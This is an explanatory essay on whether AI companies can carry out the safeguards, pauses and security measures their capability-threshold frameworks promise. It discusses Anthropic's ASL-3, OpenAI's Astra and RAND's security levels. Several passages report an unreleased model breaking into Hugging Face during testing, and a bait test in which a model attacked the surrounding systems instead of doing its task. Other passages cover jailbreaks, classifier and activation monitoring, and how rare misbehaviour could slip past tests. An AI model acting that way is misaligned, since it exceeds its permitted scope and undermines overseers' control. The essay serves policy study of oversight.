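# Can AI developers carry out the responses that capability triggers call for?

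## What is supposed to happen when a capability trigger fires?

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence model, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Several companies that build advanced models have set such thresholds in public documents called safety frameworks. They have promised to respond in certain ways once a model reaches a threshold, so the threshold works as a trigger.

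Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guidance document from the same year, describes the scheme, in which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and stand ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, compares twelve company frameworks built on roughly this pattern.

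A developer can respond in three ways. The mildest is to strengthen safeguards. Some safeguards guard against misuse by customers. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Others guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer can withhold the model from everyone or from all but a few vetted users. The most severe response is to stop training, so that the model gains no further ability until the safeguards catch up.

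Withholding a model and stopping its training address different risks. In its first framework, Anthropic (2023) separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. An unreleased model cannot help a customer build a weapon, but a thief can still copy it, and it can still act inside its developer's own network. To avoid containment risk altogether, a developer has to notice that a dangerous ability is approaching and stop training before the model acquires it. Participants in an Oxford study, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), generally agreed that different thresholds should trigger different responses, such as closer scrutiny, more safeguards, or a pause in development.

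### Karnofsky's example: a model that can coach a novice

These promises are usually called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one case in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

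His X, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious person interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to the notes, "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and the person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still both know how and want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who wanted to make one.

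Under Karnofsky's commitment, once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that would make a determined user reliably fail to get the advice, and may keep the weights only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, "or even store" it, until it can. A company that has finished training a model already has the weights, so unless it deletes them, it can comply only by having the security ready beforehand. Karnofsky therefore adds that the commitment probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

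He expected delay for two reasons. First, developers trained models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could get around the training with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Making refusals reliable was still an open research problem in 2024, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. Second, even perfect refusals would not protect a model whose weights were stolen or published, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training with a little more training. Developers could instead leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but they would have to find all of it before an expensive training run begins, and the model may end up worse at ordinary chemistry and biology.

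*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later argued that a quick, cheap fix needs no if-then commitment, because the developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible. Karnofsky reserves these commitments for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation, perhaps even invention, against threats that could plausibly cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the commitments worth writing down are the ones a developer will struggle to keep.

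Knowing whether a model has reached the tripwire is also hard. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask novices with a laboratory and the model to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers mostly use easier tasks, such as technical biology questions, reasoning that a model that fails these would fail the real task. A failure is therefore reassuring, but a model that passes may still be far from able to guide someone through building the weapon.

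### How Anthropic and OpenAI turned this into rules

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it had to have leading experts try for dozens of hours on each danger, without success, to get seriously harmful help from the model.

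To detect the threshold in time, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and at every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing. It set the tests to trigger while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. A model that barely avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still need another 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous. However, in an October 2024 review kept in its public version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to secure the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

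If a test tripped, the first RSP laid down what came next:

- If the security for the next level was already in place, Anthropic would make sure it was active and continue training.
- If not, it would pause training and examine how dangerous the model was. On finding that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
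- If the model had already passed the level, staff would lock down the weights at once, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its general pledge to pause lasted until it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A capability is Critical if it poses a new kind of threat without ready precedent.

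| Area | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | give novices meaningful help towards known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them end to end against reasonably hardened targets | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
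| AI self-improvement | help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, against a 2024 baseline | fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model at the High level needs security controls while OpenAI develops it and, for the biological and cyber categories, safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model with High cyber ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and in all three areas OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do,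 OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. After preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, was looser than either. If a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests.

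### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen organisations made a similar promise in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

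When safeguards fall short, the signatories agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could achieve that. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop both training and release. But the commitments are voluntary. Each organisation chooses its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and assesses the remaining risk itself. Signatories may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had yet to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

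### Five conditions for carrying out a response

A promise of this kind leads to a useful action only if five things hold when the moment comes.

1. Someone with the power to act accepts that the trigger has fired. The easier tests that developers can afford to run seldom settle the matter, so a person has to. At OpenAI the leadership may overrule its advisers. Under the first RSP Anthropic could decide that its own test had been too cautious.

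2. The response is specified. A company cannot install safeguards that nobody has described. In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training ASL-3 models; OpenAI's entries for Critical abilities have an order to halt in the place where a list of safeguards would go.

3. The means exist. A safeguard may be perfectly clear on paper and still be beyond anyone's skill. When it launched the RSP, Anthropic warned that ASL-4 might require methods of assurance that were unsolved research problems, such as inspecting a model's internal workings to show that it would not behave catastrophically.

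4. The developer will bear the cost. Delay costs revenue and perhaps a place at the front of the field. Karnofsky, though he favoured voluntary commitments as a way to learn, wrote that in the long run nobody should expect them to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities.

5. The response lowers risk, given what others do. If a less careful rival will soon have an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint may protect nobody. For this reason Karnofsky allowed for an "escape clause", under which a developer may drop its commitments when someone outside them is close to building more capable models. METR has drafted wording that would have the developer first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

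These conditions affect one another. If nobody has specified a safeguard, accepting that the trigger has fired means halting for an unknown length of time, which gives executives a reason to find the test results inconclusive. Executives who expect a rival to reach the same ability within months will find it harder to justify stopping to investors, and probably to themselves. A company that seems only to be interpreting its tests generously may therefore have a different underlying problem, such as not knowing how to build a safeguard.

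## Can stronger safeguards be installed in time?

A developer is most likely to carry out a response if it has described the safeguards and begun building them before the trigger fires. Anthropic had done both when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had first described the level twenty months earlier but had never applied its protections to a model.

### Anthropic's move to ASL-3

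In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards and said its teams were already building them. The relevant threshold resembled Karnofsky's tripwire. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, stayed far enough below this threshold to be released under the older ASL-2 rules. But it showed some improvement on tasks that stand in for parts of building a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold or cross it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet established that it needed them. It wanted the protections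 ready before they were needed, and it expected the first versions to need fixing.

Tests of Opus 4 gave some grounds for concern. It clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some CBRN tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold.

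Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It explained in its announcement that its policy calls for these protections on any model it has not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was far enough below. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

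Under a rule like this, a company can act before it knows whether the trigger has fired. That helps because tests take longer to give an answer as a model nears a threshold, and a developer that waits for proof may sell the model for months before getting any. But Anthropic could act while still uncertain because its safeguards were almost ready. If it had started building them only when the test results came in, the same uncertainty would have meant holding Opus 4 back, probably for months.

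### The safeguards against misuse

After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that someone trying to make a weapon would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, because the work takes a lot of knowledge and often fails. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's defences, rather than on blocking single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It worried most about jailbreaks that draw out detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field, since one that makes the model much less capable is of little use to someone who needs long and competent help.

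The main defence is a set of language models that act as classifiers. Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to a dangerous subject, and clearly acceptable. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers read what users type and what Opus 4 writes, and can block an answer in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons.

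In the original research, testers spent thousands of hours attacking this kind of classifier and found that it made jailbreaks harder to discover. Because no classifier catches everything, Anthropic added a second set that reviews conversations afterwards, more accurately but too late to interrupt them. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and works with firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Organisations with legitimate work in these fields can get exemptions from some of the blocks once Anthropic has vetted them.

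When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. A language model writes many variations on the attack, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block inputs that resemble them. In Anthropic's research, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against unfamiliar ones. Before launch, outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic developed fixes for them.

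A company can therefore repair this kind of safeguard quickly once it exists. Anthropic's activation report is vaguer about the burden of running the safeguard. It describes the extra computing as "moderate", and says that false alarms on legitimate requests had fallen significantly since the research stage and should affect only a narrow range of traffic. These are the company's judgements of its own product, and they are too imprecise to budget from.

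Testing the safeguards against better attackers took longer than patching them. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, includes a February 2026 goal to build a world-class internal team to attack the company's own defences, because it might later have to stop more sophisticated attackers. The goal was due by January 2027, and Anthropic met it on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months.

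### What it costs to watch the model itself

OpenAI has a clearer figure for the running cost of a different safeguard, which guards against misbehavior by the model itself. In July 2026, during testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

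*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring in which classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also used it whenever its forthcoming Astra model uses tools.

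If the 20 percent is added to ordinary computing use, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can do about a sixth less work while the monitoring runs, which is a large loss for a company short of computing power. But OpenAI went from the break-in to compulsory monitoring of Astra's tool use in about four weeks, so the time needed to install it was hardly the obstacle. The monitoring was missing in July because the company had misjudged its model. An alarm that comes within half an hour might be too late to prevent a fast attack, but it should cut short one that goes on for days.

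### Why model weights are harder to protect

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect the weights of Opus 4 from theft. A company can fix a weakness exposed by a jailbreak, but it cannot fix a stolen copy of the weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, reported that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. Company devices can run only approved programs. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a leading model are very large, so a low enough limit would give staff time to notice a theft and stop it. The limits were still "preliminary" at launch, and Anthropic expected them to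 become low enough only over time. By launch, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had anticipated needing.

Anthropic meant these measures to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted hacking by states. It changed its security rule shortly before the activation and left out states that target Anthropic in particular, sophisticated insiders, and insiders under a state's control. It reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase what the most capable attackers can already do. This is plausible for a model that coaches novices, but much less plausible for one that could carry out AI research by itself, because a government might want such a model very badly.

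To compare defences against such different attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels (SLs).

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside reviews |
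| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

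ASL-3 covers roughly the same attackers as SL3. Defending against stronger attackers is much harder, partly because state hackers collect zero-days, which are software flaws that are unknown to the maker and so unfixed. According to earlier RAND research, a typical zero-day stays unknown to outsiders for five years after an attacker finds it. Layered barriers can often withstand an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty may get through several layers, so the higher levels require many.

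Strong security in one area does not make up for neglect in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A company with excellent network defences can still lose its model weights through a bribed employee, a compromised component or a forgotten copy.

### Can a private company reach the top level?

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. At this level the model's weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is serving customers. Software and hardware come from the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure.

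The exception for serving customers is a serious difficulty because customers reach a model over the internet. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing special hardware that would let a company run a model for customers without exposing the weights. A company that needs SL5 before such hardware exists could still use its model internally but might have to withhold it from the public.

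The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic began to introduce a year later. Some considered these limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and disruptive. A company aiming at SL4 or SL5 is therefore spending heavily on measures whose value specialists still dispute.

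The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies, has tried to identify the work companies must start early. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to, assuming years of groundwork are already complete.

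Much of this groundwork is construction work. The rooms that give access to the weights need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against stray radio signals, and entry chambers with interlocking doors. Companies cannot add these features to an existing data centre at short notice.

Getting more secure chips also takes years. A company would need chips that protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A company that wants better chips has to influence the design before the manufacturer finishes it.

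Staff are another problem. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with interviews and close monitoring for people who handle the most sensitive material. They describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government security clearance, and leave open whether it would be enough. Governments may have to help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

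Even with all of this in place, SL5 would change a company's daily work. The weights in each secure zone would stay in a single building, and the company would have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer above a set limit. This could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues offer only a speculative workaround, in which couriers would carry updates between sites once a day. They also require companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on the model, but concede that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated opponent.

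Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposed a government-led programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against top-priority state operations, and estimated that building such facilities at full scale would cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not carry out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In an emergency, these sites could also secure a model that turned out to be dangerous only after its developer had trained it.

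Nevo was arguing for public money, and his figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. He doubted that companies would pay because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security when others do not falls behind its competitors. Anthropic has since moved towards a similar view. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now counts a RAND security level among the measures that make sense only if other companies match them. Still, by April 2026 Anthropic had begun two "moonshot R&D" projects, reportedly on information security.

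Protecting the weights would still leave a company's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack the techniques and know-how behind advanced models. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. A thief with only the methods would still need data and computing power to train a model, but might develop one with dangerous abilities sooner.

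### Why these commitments are hard to write

Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, has helped many companies write their safety frameworks. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) described what happens when the companies reach the part about extreme security.

Companies often ask whether the security requirements are commercially viable. Fewer than 30 people can be enough to build a frontier model, and someone at a company that small told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean moving the whole team onto security. A large company could absorb the work more easily, so it might keep a security promise by hiring more people, while a small company that made the same promise would have to stop its other work.

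Companies also do not know whether they can meet the strongest security requirement. Painter thought that a model able to automate AI research might call for security against states, because nobody could then say with confidence what else it might soon be able to do. But specialists still debate whether a company can keep a determined state out or only delay it. A company that promises this level of security may be promising something impossible, but promising less means accepting that a foreign government could take its most dangerous model.

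A model may also gain the dangerous ability before the security is in place. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would then feel pressure to exceed their own limits because others were doing so, which is the situation the escape clause is meant for. He wanted companies to specify in advance what the clause would require them to disclose, and he especially wanted to avoid companies continuing to pretend they had the risk under control.

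Painter still considered the commitments worth making. In his experience, they led companies to hire security staff and spend money on safeguards that they would otherwise have neglected, because executives could see that poor security might delay a future model. He also pointed out that faster progress on security would relieve much of the pressure to break the commitments.

### Weeks, months and years

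The lead times range from days to several years.

| Safeguard | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening classifiers against a newly found jailbreak | Days to weeks | Anthropic's target in 2025 |
| Making monitoring compulsory for a further model | About four weeks, then roughly 20 percent more computing | OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, as Constantin reported it |
| Building classifiers for a new danger, and weight security against criminals | At least seven months, with plans already written | Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3 |
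| Building a stronger internal team to attack the safeguards | Seven and a half months | Anthropic's goal of February 2026 |
| Weight security against the most capable states | Years of groundwork, then up to six months | The aim of Thiergart and colleagues; no company has announced reaching this level |

Safeguards that take months to build can be ready in time if the developer starts when a model first shows warning signs, or preferably one model earlier, as Anthropic did. Security against states requires a much earlier decision, because a company would have to pay for buildings, chips and vetted staff years ahead, based on a forecast, to have them ready when a test result arrives. If its commitment takes effect only when that result comes in, the company can put off the spending until it is too late.

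## What happens when the required safeguards have not been defined?

OpenAI and Anthropic had published thresholds for the most dangerous abilities but had not described the safeguards that a model beyond them would need. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it might already have such a model, though it still had not described the safeguards.

### OpenAI's instruction to halt

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of its revised framework, said that High and Critical "map to specific operational commitments". That was roughly true for High, since the framework included an appendix of example safeguards against misuse, misbehavior by the model and theft. For Critical cyber ability, the framework only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

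Read literally, the instruction ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards in writing. A separate rule requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. It is also unclear what has to stop. "Further development" could mean training the same model further, training its successors, or even running the tests and safety training that OpenAI would need to design the safeguards.

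Early readers disagreed about how much the rule promised. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Critical to mean that a company should not train the model further, and should ideally go back to an earlier saved version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, argued that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, and that "sufficiently minimize" could serve as the standard for any level of danger because it does not specify how sure the company has to be.

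### Four weeks from doubt to release

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of Astra's reasoning wherever it acts through tools. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

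According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework calls for a "halt" when a model has a Critical ability, but OpenAI had so far said only that Astra might have one. For a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, the framework calls for additional safeguards during development, so OpenAI could use its text to defend slowing development instead of halting it.

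On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. By then OpenAI had drawn up new security requirements for its research systems and applied the strictest of them to Astra. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the requirements and went ahead. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them into the new environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

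OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer if its browser merely opened a file.

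In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release. According to AFP, the rollout to selected customers began on 3 September, four weeks after OpenAI first found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

If the order to halt applied only from the formal designation, it never took effect, because OpenAI had its list of safeguards ready on the day it called the model Critical. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after a pause. Nothing in the published account suggests that OpenAI delayed the designation to avoid a halt, and it was running further tests in the meantime. But a company that did want to avoid one could wait to designate a model until its list of safeguards was ready, since the company decides when the evidence is complete.

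### When the safeguards were set, and who approved them

Few of the safeguards that OpenAI listed for Astra predate the summer in which it discovered the model's ability.

| Safeguard | When OpenAI introduced it |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse | With GPT-5.6, before Astra |
| Stronger isolation of training and test systems from the internet and from other internal networks | In the weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face; compulsory for Astra by 18 August |
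| Monitoring of Astra's reasoning wherever it acts through tools | Announced on 7 August, the day after the finding |
| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and stricter limits for accounts that look risky | Announced on 1 September |
| Monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions while customers use the model | Announced on 1 September |

OpenAI therefore chose most of the measures when it already had the model, or after another of its models had broken into a real company. The framework had led readers to expect a standard for Critical models before any such model existed. A standard written afterwards may fit the model better, but its writers already know what they can install by the planned release date, and outsiders cannot tell whether that knowledge determined the standard.

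OpenAI's published evidence is of mixed strength. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59 percent, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's training. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and account checks for requests that get past the refusals. Whether the whole system is safe enough depends heavily on those later layers. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for them but promised more detail at launch.

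To test for misbehavior by the model itself, OpenAI used the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It planted bait in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra does not often cheat in such situations, but weaker evidence about rare or concealed misbehavior. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued more generally that a model that wanted to defeat its safeguards could act so seldom that no test would catch it.

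The Safety Advisory Group, which only advises OpenAI's leadership, can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or call for stronger safeguards. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In August, OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, but in September it presented the verdict as its own and cited no outside approval.

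The company did accept some disruption for its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by late 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) came out earlier, in May, but it explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, sets out the practices themselves. The Preparedness Framework's April 2025 entries for Critical ability in biology and in AI self-improvement still consist mainly of an order to halt. Astra's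 safeguards are designed mostly for hacking risks, so OpenAI would have to work out much of its response again for a model that could design a new pathogen.

### Anthropic stops defining the next level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, which was a firmer commitment than OpenAI's. If Anthropic kept this promise, it would always have defined one level more than it needed.

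According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that promise ended on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the company activated ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

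The explanation is partly convincing. A model might be close to automating AI research but still give poor advice on weapons, and a single numbered level would not distinguish the two abilities. This supports defining safeguards separately for each threshold, but it hardly justifies leaving them undefined.

In the same update, Anthropic defined more thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two, with one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic gave more detail on the matching safeguards. Even so, when it announced in May 2025 that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection, it had described the capabilities that would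 trigger ASL-4 but not the safeguards that ASL-4 would require.

Version 3 of the policy removed the gap by dropping future levels. Anthropic now uses ASL labels only for protections it already applies. It had found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and it prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. For each threshold, the policy now lists separately what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to the whole industry.

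The two entries differ most for a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that had dramatically accelerated AI progress. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that the model will not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its own insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the model to do great harm, and that the model has not picked up dangerous goals in training.

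Anthropic's plan for itself is to finish ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess the model's behavior systematically, and publish progress reports. It expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic's first policy called for a pause when a required safeguard had not been defined. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning, and the company's firm promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

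### Should a missing definition stop development?

One argument for halting is that a company that cannot say what would make a model acceptably safe is badly placed to say that its existing safeguards are enough. A halt also gives the company a reason to define the required safeguards early. Without it, a company loses nothing by leaving them undefined, and keeps more freedom by preparing less. In Painter's experience, companies spent money on security because poor security might delay a future model, which is some evidence that this kind of pressure works.

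Some advocates would go further and start the halt as soon as a model looks potentially dangerous, keeping it in force until AI safety researchers agreed on the right measures and the company had installed them. This would prevent a company from approving its own list of safeguards, but the halt might never end, because agreement among researchers is hard to reach. RAND's experts, for example, could not agree on whether any system would seriously hinder a leading state from stealing model weights.

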